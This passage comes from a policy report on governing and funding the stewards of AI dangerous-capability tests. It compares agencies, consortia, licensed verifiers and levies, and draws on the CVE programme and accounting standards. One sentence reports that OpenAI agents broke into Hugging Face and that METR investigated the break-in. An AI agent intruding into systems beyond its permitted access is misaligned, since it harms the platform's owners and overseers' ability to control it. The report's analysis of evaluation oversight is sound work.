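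A prototype with dozens of researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million a year, nearly nine times CAISSI's. Even then, the laboratory would not match industry salaries. The Federation expects freedom to publish and interesting research to make up some of the difference, and notes that senior people already leave companies for universities that pay much less.

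A laboratory like this would be independent of the AI companies, but much less independent of the government. The sponsor sets its goals, funds it and decides whether to renew its contract. The Federation acknowledges complaints that the Energy Department micromanaged its laboratories, that agencies renewed contracts without properly considering alternatives, and that some centres drifted beyond their missions. MITRE also runs the CVE programme, which nearly lapsed in 2025 because it too depended on a federal contract. Better-paid contractors would probably have obeyed the reported order to stop publishing in June 2026, as CAISSI's staff did, unless their contract gave them a right to publish.

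An agency foundation has the narrower purpose of raising private money for public work. Congress authorises it as a charity with its own board, and it pays for projects that support the agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate*, written while President Biden's AI order was in force, proposed such a foundation, with board members from industry, academia, advocacy groups and NIST. The foundation could pay for fellowships, rapid evaluations of new systems and large prizes for new benchmarks.

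The Federation would be modelled on the CDC Foundation, which has raised $2.2 billion since 1995 for some 1,400 health programmes and moved quickly during the pandemic. But gifts to such foundations have raised concerns about donor influence. The National Football League was accused of trying to influence who would get money for a brain disease study it was funding through the foundation of the National Institutes of Health. Coca-Cola gave the CDC Foundation money for research on obesity and diet. The Federation would therefore give donors no say over projects and ban anonymous gifts.

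Those rules would stop a donor from choosing a project, but a fundraiser could still guess what the donor would like. In the laboratory proposal, the Federation itself concluded that a NIST foundation could not provide enough sustained technical capacity. A foundation would therefore make a poor steward, though it could pay for the steward's new questions.

### Consensus bodies and the zero drafts

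NIST already has a procedure for passing some of its work on AI testing to private organizations. It prepares a "zero draft", a full draft of a standard, before any standards committee starts work. NIST asks outsiders which topics to choose, publishes a concept paper, writes a draft and revises it after comments. It then submits the result to a consensus standards body as a proposal. The body's committee then controls the text, and NIST expects the text to change.

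The zero drafts project is a deliberate handoff, with the type of recipient settled from the start, but it covers very little. The testing draft will offer a general framework and leave out specific methods. Of the items in the earlier inventory, it would supply only part of the protocol text, and no questions, software or pass mark. The project is also slow. NIST put up its page in March 2025, and the testing draft was still an outline at the end of July 2026. A companion draft on documenting models and datasets had reached its first public version, with comments open until September. Neither draft had reached the committee stage, which zero drafts are meant to shorten.

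In its objections to SB 813, the California Chamber of Commerce argued for consensus bodies because they bring together thousands of experts in specialised committees over many years. This breadth is an advantage, since a developer who helped write a protocol will find it harder to call the protocol unfair. But the process is slow, and it also favours companies, which can afford to send people to meetings for years when most charities can't. And a committee open to the developers under test can't very well write questions meant to be hidden from them.

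Such a body could still be useful under an arrangement like Ada's. ISO and its sister organisation IEC held the compiler-testing rules, which hardly changed, while a separate authority maintained the tests. For AI, an international standard could set the rules for appeals, version numbers and changes, while a faster organisation maintained the test questions.

### MLCommons and the NIST AI Consortium

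An industry consortium is easier to start, because companies can agree to form one. Its members elect or appoint the leadership and pay for the work. The Ada Resource Association was one such consortium. The Frontier Model Forum is another, and it may become the channel for the White House accord.

MLCommons is a broader example, with more than 125 members. In 2025, MLCommons' *Get Involved* listed annual dues of $90,000 for companies with 500 or more employees and $18,000 for smaller ones, plus a joining fee equal to a year's dues. Companies of either size could vote, as could academics, who joined free. Non-profits and government bodies paid the company rates but joined as observers without a vote. A government that gave MLCommons a standard and joined on these terms would pay $90,000 a year and have no vote on what happened to the standard.

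People whose organisations are not members of MLCommons can still do some of its work, because the group that develops AILuminate, its benchmark for harmful answers, is open to them. The benchmark launched in December 2024 with over 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of hazard. None of the models tested had advance knowledge of the prompts or access to the model that graded the answers, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

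So a consortium can keep secrets from the companies it tests, at least at launch. But the example is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers want to do well on AILuminate, just as compiler vendors wanted to pass the Ada tests. A consortium has a harder task when its paying members would prefer that its test find little.

The NIST AI Consortium is quite a different kind of organisation, though it sounds similar. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reported that its members include state and local governments, non-profits, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. It began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and MLCommons announced that it had joined in the early days. NIST renamed the consortium and widened its remit in May 2026. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* list six task groups, including one for the zero draft on testing, one for evaluation methods and a revived one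 for chemical and biological security.

NIST screens applicants and signs a research agreement with each member. The agreement prescribes the wording members may use about the consortium in public, and members must send NIST drafts of opinion pieces for clearance before publishing them. Members who need clearance to comment can't hold a steward to account, though these rules may be sensible for a research project because they stop companies from advertising a NIST endorsement they don't have. The consortium in its present form could not be the steward, but it is a good place to recruit a future steward's experts.

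### How independent is AI Verify?

In a multistakeholder non-profit, companies, civil society, technical experts and often governments make decisions together. Its founders incorporate it and divide the board seats in a charter, and a government can then transfer a standard to it by contract. ICANN is the usual model. No single owner can order such a body to suppress a result, but the lack of an owner also makes a bad board hard to remove.

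Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which the government founded in 2023 to develop AI testing tools, looks like an example. An early list in *About artificial intelligence (AI)*, from the government's digital-sector agency, IMDA, names seven premier members: Aicadium, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and IMDA itself. Under the foundation's charter, each has one vote on the governing committee. A quorum is two-thirds of these members and decisions need a majority, so with seven members, five could meet and three of them could decide. IBM owns Red Hat, so two of the seven votes belong to related companies. The chair may appoint other representatives, for example from civil society, but they have no vote. Proceedings are confidential unless the committee waives the rule.

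What these votes are about matters more than who wins them. The committee mostly provides "guidance" on strategy, products and membership. A footnote to the charter states that premier and general members are not legally members of the company and have none of the rights that company law gives to members. *About the Foundation* describes the AI Verify Foundation as a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA.

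Legally, AI Verify is a government subsidiary with an industry advisory committee. Singapore has involved companies without giving up control. This arrangement gives the tools a stable home but is a poor precedent for a handoff. Users do have some protection because the foundation releases its code under an open licence, so anyone unhappy with its direction can continue developing a copy, as with Inspect.

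A true multistakeholder steward could give votes to people a dangerous model might harm, such as hospital operators in the case of a cyber test. It could also employ vetted staff to write hidden test questions that its board never sees. The objections are mainly practical, since each additional group slows decisions and small charities may not have anyone who can argue about scoring rules with a developer's engineers.

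### Licensing private verifiers

Most of the recent American proposals rely on private bodies under government supervision. US accounting standards work roughly this way, with one private body writing the rules and a public regulator overseeing it. The AI proposals would instead license many "independent verification organisations" to check developers, and they include much less about who maintains the tests.

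Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Under the draft, CAISSI's director would license and oversee the verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would give that job to a new under secretary of commerce instead. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill would require each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

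The main concern is supervision. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the bill creates the under secretary's office in a single line among the definitions, although most of the scheme depends on that office. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, so the whole system would answer to one politician.

| Plan | Who decides what is safe enough | Who checks the developer |
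|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | CAISSI | Verifiers that CAISSI licenses |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | The under secretary sets minimum requirements, and the verifier judges whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Verifiers that the under secretary licenses |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed 2026) | A state commission, through voluntary standards | Auditors on a state register |
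| Illinois SB 315 (passed by the legislature, May 2026) | Largely the developer, in its own published framework | An outside auditor, every year |
| Anthropic's framework | CAISSI | Independent evaluators, possibly licensed |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISSI sets only the audit method | An auditor that the developer retains |

The comparison of the two company plans draws on Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom sponsored the California bill and favours licensed verifiers, so its view that OpenAI's plan is the weakest is not neutral. According to the Assembly committee, California's commission must review its standards at least once a year, which makes it the clearest steward in the table. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards, but hardly any exist for AI.

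The case for licensing rests on competition. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* traced the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. Verifiers would have a reason to improve because developers would avoid any with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive, though developers may also avoid those with a reputation for being strict.

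### A network of government institutes

Governments could instead share the job among themselves. The American centre founded the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in November 2024. Its ten members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, and each answers to its own government.

The members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations that they published in February. Two months is quick for ten governments, but agreeing on good practice is much easier than agreeing on a pass mark that could delay one member's biggest company.

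Unlike a national body, a network can keep the tests going if one government loses interest, provided the other members hold copies. But NIST said it was taking part to advance American interests and values, and other members presumably have their own interests. Members would also have to trust each other with hidden questions, including any based on unfixed flaws. The network seems better suited to comparing methods and holding spare copies of less sensitive material than to running a test from day to day.

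### Forum shopping

If several bodies can approve a model, its developer can look for the friendliest. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, analyses this behaviour among companies seeking a standards body's endorsement for a technology. In their model, the owner wants the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users. Users need little persuading if the technology is attractive, so its owner can choose a friendly body, while the owner of a less attractive one needs a tougher body or has to offer users concessions.

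In that model, users suffer if the technology is bad, so they discount a soft endorsement, which limits the shopping. But when the tests are for dangerous abilities, much of the harm falls on people other than the users. A company that buys an AI model to write software loses little if the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital, so it may not care which steward approved the model. Insurers and governments might care, but only if they bear the cost or insist on a particular test.

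The model in the earlier cyber test scores 66 with three attempts per program and 30 with one. If two stewards used those two protocols with the same pass mark of 50, the model would pass only under the one that allows three attempts, and its developer would have a reason to choose that steward.

A developer can benefit from shopping among stewards even when all of them are equally strict. A model that finds 55% of such flaws in the long run should trigger the safeguards, but on 100 randomly drawn programs it has about a 13.5% chance of scoring 49 or less. If three stewards each draw their own 100 programs and the developer may rely on the lowest score, the chance that the model avoids the safeguards rises to 1 − 0.865³, or about 35%. Counting the highest score instead would remove the benefit of shopping but cause more false alarms. A model that finds 45% of flaws would trigger a false alarm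 from a single steward about 18% of the time, and from at least one of three about 45% of the time.

The argument against competing stewards for the same pass mark doesn't apply to having several testers. Under the Ada rules, a vendor could choose among laboratories, but every laboratory had to use the same suite. AI testing could do the same, and also require testers to register each run before it starts and report every result to the government. Somebody other than the developer could also assign the tester, as in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). In the table of plans above, California's scheme is voluntary, and the other five appear to let the developer choose the tester.

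A single steward also has a drawback, because nobody can compare its results with a rival's. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in this area. This would stop developers from shopping between states, but it would also remove the chance for a stricter state to expose a weak federal test. A second steward that ran its own test for comparison, without the power to approve anything, would keep most of the benefit of having a rival.

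### The candidates compared

None of the eight does well on all three yardsticks, which is another reason to divide the parts of a standard among different bodies. For hidden questions about dangerous abilities, the realistic choices are an agency or a contractor-run laboratory, because the others either admit the developers or have no staff for the work. A consortium or a non-profit could take on the public questions and software with much less risk.

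In the table, E marks entries based on evidence from a real body, often a single case, and A marks entries based on argument.

| Kind of body | Legitimacy | Responsiveness | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Clear legal authority (A), but CAISSI's silence has drawn complaints (E) | Varies with money and staff, as the British and American institutes suggest (E) | Good against developers (A), poor against ministers (E) |
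| Contractor-run federal laboratory | Borrowed from its sponsor (A) | About 17 months to set up (E), easier hiring afterwards (A) | Good against developers (A), weak against the sponsor (E) |
| Agency foundation | Weak as a sole steward (A) | Can raise money fast in a crisis (E) | Donors have faced accusations of steering research (E) |
| Consensus standards body | Strong, through open committees (A) | Slow (A); NIST's preparatory draft on testing was an outline after 16 months (E) | Favours those who can afford years of meetings (A) |
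| Industry consortium | Weak outside the industry; MLCommons gives non-profits no vote (E) | Fast when members want the result (A) | Poor for tests that members would rather fail (A) |
| Multistakeholder non-profit | Potentially the strongest (A); AI Verify is too close to government to settle it (E) | Slower with each added interest (A) | Good if no group dominates the votes or the money (A) |
| Licensed private verifiers | Depends on who writes the test (A) | Competition rewards speed (A) | Poor where developers choose their verifier (A) |
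| Network of government institutes | Good among member governments (A) | Two months from a meeting to a list of practices (E), probably far longer for a pass mark (A) | Good against any one company (A); members pursue national interests (E) |

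## Paying the steward

Whoever takes over a test as its steward needs money to pay staff, and a steward that is independent on paper may not be in practice if one payer can ruin it. The money can come from a government contract, membership dues, donations, a fee for each test, or a levy (a compulsory fee on the industry, set by a formula). For each source, it helps to ask whether a payer can threaten the steward and whether the money can stop suddenly.

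| Source of money | Can a payer threaten the steward? | Can the money stop suddenly? |
|---|---|---|
| Government contract | Yes, since there is usually only one payer | Yes, when the contract expires or the agency's budget shrinks |
| Membership dues | Hardly, if many members pay similar amounts | Rarely, though members can leave at renewal |
| Donations | Yes, if a few donors give most of the money | Yes, unless donors sign pledges for several years |
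| Test fees | Yes, if developers can go to another tester | Usually fades as demand falls, as with Ada |
| Levy | No single company can, but legislators can | Only if the law changes or officials hold up the fee |

A steward can also lose its money when nobody wishes it harm. This nearly happened to the world's main catalogue of software flaws.

### The CVE contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that a hospital, a software maker and a security firm can tell that they are discussing the same one. Hundreds of organisations, including many software vendors, may issue the numbers. The non-profit MITRE runs the programme under a contract with CISA, the cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security. (Despite the similar initials, CISA is a different body from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.)

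On 15 April 2025 a MITRE vice president, Yosry Barsoum, warned the programme's board by letter that the contract would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that MITRE planned to keep the website up but stop adding new flaws to the list. The next morning, the board announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to continue the work, but had not yet said how it would be funded. That afternoon MITRE announced that it had "incremental funding", which turned out to be an 11-month extension.

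CISA was facing deep cuts to its budget and staff, and several people close to the programme told KrebsOnSecurity that its funding had been in doubt until the last minute on earlier occasions too. Nobody seems to have been trying to punish MITRE. Because the programme had a single funder, an ordinary delay in a government office was enough to put it at risk.

Federal money paid for only about 2,264 of the nearly 23,500 records added to the CVE catalogue in six months of 2025, or 9.6%, according to The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo*. Some 300 other organisations supplied the rest. But their work depended on the website and about a dozen analysts, which the federal contract also supported, so the government could stop all new records by withdrawing its money. An AI steward could end up in the same position if volunteers wrote most of its public questions while one ministry paid for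 the servers and the staff who release new versions.

Members of the CVE programme's board asked for the exact terms of CISA's $57.8 million contract with MITRE, including payments and work items, but had received no answer by September 2025. KrebsOnSecurity found an award of about $40 million for the previous year. It is hard to tell what the CVE programme alone costs, because the two figures may cover different periods and MITRE's work for CISA includes a related catalogue of weakness types.

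### CISA's case against private custody

In September 2025 CISA published its case for keeping the programme, *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*. In it Andersen, the agency's head of cybersecurity, wrote that private entities face conflicts of interest, "prioritizing shareholder value over national security". According to a planning document released with the post, a software company may have to choose between telling its customers about a flaw and protecting its sales and reputation. If such companies controlled the catalogue, they could be slow to assign numbers to flaws in their own products.

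CISA's objection is a good argument against control by vendors, but the CVE Foundation wants to run the programme as a charity, which has no shareholders. A charity could still have a conflict of interest, depending on who funds it. If four large software makers provided most of the budget, the objection would apply to the foundation almost as much as to a company.

CISA's argument also leaves out the government's own conflicts of interest. In its first press release, the foundation mentioned longstanding worries about the neutrality of a global resource with a single government sponsor. Board members who spoke anonymously to The Record wanted the U.S. government to keep contributing in a supporting role, alongside other governments and companies. CISA seems to accept part of this point, since it promised in the same planning document to look for "potential mechanisms for diversified funding".

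The extension ran out in March 2026 without another scare. Reports that month described more durable funding, but CISA did not disclose the terms. In July, Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE board and former CISA official, wrote in a post for the security company runZero (2026) that the agency still paid "on a year-to-year basis". Both accounts could be right if CISA moved the programme to a safer part of its budget but still renews the contract annually. Outsiders can't check, so a company that builds its security tools around CVE numbers doesn't know how long the money will last. For the same reason, an AI steward with undisclosed funding would have trouble persuading insurers to write its tests into their policies.

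The CVE programme's workload is growing quickly, partly because AI finds more flaws. The programme expected to catalogue about 45,000 flaws in 2025 and had passed 67,000 for 2026 by mid-September, according to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026). CISA published that plan on 23 September and promised to keep "leading, growing and sustaining" the programme. Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck complained that many of the plan's possible measures of success could already be measured, but that nobody shared them publicly. Some experts have questioned whether CISA should remain the steward while its budget is shrinking.

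### The attempt to write CISA's role into law

The scare of 2025 led two House members, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, to propose putting the programme into law through an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the plan in June in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*.

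According to runZero, any money Congress gave the programme would remain available until CISA had spent it, whereas most federal budgets lapse at the end of the year. CISA could also accept voluntary contributions from abroad. These terms would make a sudden stop less likely, but Congress would still have to approve the money first.

The amendment would do little about threats from the payer, and might make them worse. CISA would become the programme's operator as well as its sponsor. The board would have at most 15 members, and CISA's director would appoint all the rotating ones. CISA now holds three of 24 seats and appoints nobody else. As some protection, the director would have to consider outside recommendations and could dismiss members only for specified causes such as neglect of duty. Beardsley, who might lose his own seat, welcomed the prospect of a board with real authority over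 the operator, but worried that other countries would start their own catalogues if this one formally belonged to the US government.

The attempt appears to have stalled. On 29 June 2026 the House Rules Committee cleared the proposal for debate as Amendment 812. The next day the House voted down the terms of debate for the whole bill, so members never voted on the amendment. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes*. But the list of amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* has nothing under Ramirez or Whitesides, so the CVE text probably did not get into the House bill.

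The Senate's draft did not mention CVE, and Democrats had blocked that draft in a dispute over the Iran war. Negotiators could still add the CVE text to a final compromise. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that CISA officials saw benefits in a legal foundation but warned against rules that would make the programme hard to adapt. By early December there was no public sign that the proposal had become law.

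### Dues, donations and test fees

Dues spread the risk better than a contract does. At the $90,000 a year that MLCommons charged large companies in 2025, a steward that needed $20 million would need about 222 members, and losing any one of them would cost it less than half a percent of its budget. But it would be hard to find 222 organisations that care enough about a test of dangerous abilities to join. A handful of developers would probably pay most of the bill, and if they all disliked a strict test, it would hardly matter that the other members could outvote any one of them.

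Donations can come from people with fewer conflicts of interest. The Decoder reported that AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies, raised $7.5 million, some of it from those companies' employees. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. An employee who gives personally doesn't have a product to protect the way an employer does, and many small donors are less likely to all take offense at once. But $7.5 million would fund a steward that spends $20 million a year for four and a half months, after which it would have to raise more.

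A pooled fund would weaken the link between a donor and any particular result. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit manage such a fund for AI assessors, as the Meridian Institute initially did for the AI Safety Fund. The fund would need criteria for who counts as an independent assessor, such as a record of testing models for weaknesses and strong internal security. With the non-profit managing the money, a developer could not simply pay the assessor it liked best, but it could still stop giving to the fund.

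Test fees come directly from the developer being examined. Laboratories that manufacturers pay to test their products have the same problem. Developers sometimes fund the test questions too, as OpenAI did for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. They can also pay in kind. METR investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text in which providers bill for their models, and OpenAI paid for them, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI. But few independent evaluators could afford such a bill, so a developer could limit an investigation by providing fewer credits.

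A commenter on the KrebsOnSecurity report suggested charging software companies for the CVE programme according to how many flaws they had, which would give every company a reason to report fewer. For the same reason, a steward of AI tests shouldn't charge developers more when a test flags their model, or bill them for each extra test they request.

### Benchmarks as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. CISA uses the term for CVE data, which it wants to keep free. A published test score is similar, because an insurer, a ministry and a rival developer can all read it without paying for the test.

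*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) works out what this means for spending. In its model, a benchmark score consists of a system's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. The noise shrinks as the benchmark's validity, *B*, rises. A question adds most to validity when its difficulty is close to what the best models can do, and it adds less if it has leaked into their training data.

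Let *V*(*B*) be the value of a valid benchmark to everyone and *C*(*I*) the cost of investing an amount *I* in it. Society does best by maximising *V*(*B*) − *C*(*I*). A private producer receives only a fraction α of the value, between 0 and 1, so it maximises α*V*(*B*) − *C*(*I*). It stops investing when spending more would cost it more than it would earn, even though the extra spending would still benefit everyone else.

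The gap between what a producer spends and what is best for society can be large. Suppose the value rises with the square root of spending and the best amount for society is $20 million a year. Spending then varies with α², the square of the producer's share of the value. A producer that receives half the value would spend only a quarter as much, or $5 million, and one that receives a fifth would spend $800,000. SQL testing had a similar gap. It saved far more than it cost, but the vendors still would not take it over.

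The model's conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that α is less than one, so it shows that there is a shortfall but not how large it is. Hidden questions complicate the argument, because a steward can refuse to run them for anyone who hasn't paid and so recover part of the value through fees. But a developer may lose from a better test of dangerous abilities, because it is more likely to trigger safeguards on the developer's model. That developer's α would be below zero, a case that Esposito and Zhang do not consider. Such a developer would pay for a worse test, so the argument for compulsory funding is stronger here than for ordinary benchmarks.

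The paper also argues that costs will rise because, as models improve, only leading experts, who are scarce, can write questions that the best models still get wrong. Its evidence on their pay comes from micro1, a platform that supplies expert labour and so benefits when people think that labour is valuable. Still, models have outgrown benchmarks quickly before, as when systems passed the human score on the language benchmark SuperGLUE after 18 months. A steward with a fixed budget could replace fewer questions each year, so any levy needs an annual budget review or a formula that raises it as the industry grows.

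### Twenty million dollars from six developers

Suppose a steward needs $20 million a year, with $11 million going to staff, secure computers and test software, and $9 million to new hidden questions. Six hypothetical developers pay in proportion to their AI revenue, and developer A is by far the biggest. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Developer | Donation, before A withdraws | Donation, after A withdraws | Levy, A wants to stop paying | Levy, A leaves the market |
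|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8.33 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.00 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.33 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| **Total** | **20** | **12** | **20** | **20** |

If the steward relies on donations, A can stop giving the week after its model sets off the alarm, leaving the steward with $12 million. The steward can't cut staff or computers immediately, so if running costs stay at $11 million, only $1 million remains for new questions. Its income has fallen by 40%, but its budget for the new questions that keep the test useful has fallen by 89%. The other five could fill the gap by each paying two-thirds more, but each would prefer the others to do it, and B might wonder why it should pay over $8 million when A pays nothing.

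A can influence the steward without leaving. Suppose the steward's director is considering a protocol change that would make A's model trigger the alarm, and thinks there is a 25% chance that A would withdraw in response. The expected loss is $2 million a year, as much as E and F contribute together. The director shouldn't let that affect the decision, but it would be hard to ignore.

Under a levy, A owes its $8 million for as long as it sells models in the country, even if it objects to the test. If A leaves the market, the formula divides the same $20 million among the others. Their bills rise by two-thirds, which could be a nasty surprise for a small company. A reserve can soften the increase. If the five remaining developers cover a third of the gap in the first year, two-thirds in the second and all of it from the third, the reserve has to supply $5.33 million in the first year and $2.67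 million in the second, or $8 million in total.

The steward could also cap each developer's share at 25%, so that no donor could withdraw more than $5 million. A and B would then both pay $5 million, and F's bill would rise from $1 million to about $1.43 million. A cap might justify asking small developers to pay more if the money is donated, but there is much less reason for one under a levy, because A can't withdraw its money in protest.

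### The accounting standards levy

Such a levy has funded American accounting standards for more than 20 years. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body founded in 1973, writes the accounting rules for listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could write them itself but recognises the board's rules instead. Before 2002 the board relied on publication sales and on voluntary contributions, mainly from companies and accounting firms that had to follow its rules.

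A sister organisation's fundraising shows the risk of that arrangement. In 2001 the foundation behind the new International Accounting Standards Board was raising money from companies, including the energy trader Enron. In an internal email discussing a gift of $500,000 over five years, Enron's auditor mentioned that an Enron executive wanted to know if the money would bring access to the people setting the rules. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal later that year.

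Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under section 109, listed companies pay an annual fee, in proportion to their stock market value, to support the recognised standard setter. They owe it even if they disagree with the latest rule. The fee can't exceed what the standard setter needs, and the SEC reviews it every year, but Congress doesn't have to approve the funding.

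The board's fight over stock options is the best test of whether this made it more independent. In 1993, while it still relied on contributions, the board proposed that companies count options given to employees as an expense. Technology companies objected fiercely. The Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the plan, and in late 1994 the board settled for disclosure in the notes to the accounts. It tried again after it had the levy. In July 2004 the House voted 312 to 111 to block most of the new rule, but the board issued it in December.

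The levy probably helped, since companies could no longer threaten to stop their contributions. But Enron had also made flattering accounts much harder to defend, the Senate did not take up the House bill, and the international board had adopted a similar rule earlier in 2004. One before-and-after comparison can't separate the levy's effect from that of the change in politics.

Five years later, during the financial crisis, the board gave way to pressure from Congress. Banks wanted more freedom in valuing assets whose market prices had collapsed. At a hearing on 12 March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told the board's chairman, Robert Herz, to act quickly or Congress would. On 2 April the board approved changes that gave banks more room for judgement. The changes could be defended on their merits, because some markets had almost stopped working, but three weeks is suspiciously fast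 for a body that usually consults for months. The levy did not protect the board because the threat was that Congress would overrule it by law.

The fee has not been entirely safe either. Since 2013 the White House budget office has treated spending from it as subject to the automatic federal spending cuts, although the money comes from companies. In 2025 House Republicans reportedly used a spending bill to try to block the fee until the board withdrew a new rule on tax disclosures.

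The levy meant that individual companies could no longer withhold the board's funding, but Congress could still pressure the board, sometimes at the urging of those same companies. The pressure could be worse in AI. Thousands of listed companies share the accounting fee, and most pay too little to make lobbying worthwhile. An AI levy might fall on six companies that already meet the president's task force together. Legislators who create one should therefore set the formula in the statute and ensure that nobody who can ask for a different test result also reviews the annual budget.

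### The clearinghouse proposal

The AI proposal closest to a levy came from the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026. In its memo, the federation complained that claims about safety rest on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. Under its proposal, developers would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors to examine their models, help new auditors enter the market and assign one to each job.

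Test fees are dangerous when a developer can use them to reward a particular auditing firm. If the clearinghouse assigned auditors, a developer's payment would support auditing in general. An auditor who upset a developer could still get work from the clearinghouse the next month, and the developer could not shop for a friendlier one.

However, the industry fee would be opt-in. A developer that disliked its auditor's findings might leave the scheme, which would shift the threat from the auditor to the clearinghouse. In the budget example, the clearinghouse would be in the donation columns of the table. The developers with the most to hide might also never join. Fathom's plan for licensed verifiers is also opt-in, and Fathom expects companies to join for a trusted signal and legal clarity. Those benefits might keep a developer in the scheme if they were valuable and stopped as soon as it left.

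The proposal's memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. It concludes that Congress needs to give agencies a meaningful role in overseeing private auditors. But officials who could influence a public testing centre could also influence which auditor is assigned to which company. Choosing auditors by lot from those with the right skills, and publishing the draw, would reduce that influence.

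The memo's four recommendations don't set money aside for maintaining the tests either. They would pay for auditors, who would still need good hidden questions. The clearinghouse could add the steward's costs to the price of each audit. At 40 audits a year, an extra $500,000 per audit would bring in $20 million. If developers released fewer models and needed only 20 audits, the steward would receive half as much, but its questions would go stale just as fast. An annual charge based on revenue would be steadier.

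A compulsory levy needs a law, and the CVE amendment shows how easily a proposed law can fail to get through Congress. Until one passes, the clearinghouse could write some of the same protection into its contracts. Each developer could join for five years and owe one more year's fee if it left early. For developer A, that fee would be $8 million, exactly enough to cover the three-year transition in the budget example.

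## Dividing seats and votes to limit capture

A levy stops developers from threatening a steward's income, but they can still skew its decisions through its board members and the staff who run its tests. This can happen without bribery, and often without anyone doing anything they would be ashamed of.

### Capture without bribery

Suppose the steward of the invented cyber test proposes to give models three attempts at each program instead of one. One developer's model would then set off the alarm, which might delay a release worth $200 million. For a hospital that criminals might one day attack with the model, the change would only slightly reduce a small risk. Given these stakes, it makes sense that the developer will send two engineers and a lawyer to the meeting and the hospital will send nobody.

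The AI companies' engineers will probably be the best-informed participants. They know what their model does with more time or better tools, and their company holds the records that would prove it. If they report that extra attempts hardly change the score, an outsider would need access to the model and many runs to check. The engineers may well believe what they say, since people who have spent years building something tend to think it is safe. Staff who hear every week that the model is safe, and hear the opposite view twice a year, will start to find the engineers' view reasonable.

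Members who attend regularly also gain influence over a committee's decisions. Suppose a committee has 15 members, six from developers and nine from elsewhere. The six attend as part of their jobs and make 95% of the meetings, while the nine have other work and make 60%. On average, 5.7 developer members and 5.4 others are present, so developers have slightly more than half the votes in the room with only 40% of the seats.

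A government can capture a steward much faster. It can replace the director or order the staff to stop publishing, as officials reportedly did at CAISSI. Developers usually want a more lenient test, whereas a minister's preference may depend on which company made the model. Even if a single funder, whether a ministry, a company or a charity, wants no particular result, staff can do harm by guessing what would please it and avoiding everything else. Reducing one kind of capture can also make another worse. For example, adding seats for officials dilutes the developers' votes and strengthens the minister's.

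### The Building Research Establishment

Britain's Building Research Establishment (BRE), which investigates fires and tests building materials, had trouble with both its commercial customers and the government. The government privatised it in March 1997. In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The public Grenfell Tower Inquiry published its findings on BRE in its *Phase 2 Report* in September 2024.

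BRE did nearly every job in the fire testing of external walls. It developed BS 8414, a test that exposes a large mock-up of a wall to fire, and published BR 135, the criteria for passing. For many years no other organisation in the country could run the test, and manufacturers paid BRE to run it on walls containing their products. BRE also drafted amendments to the government's fire-safety guidance.

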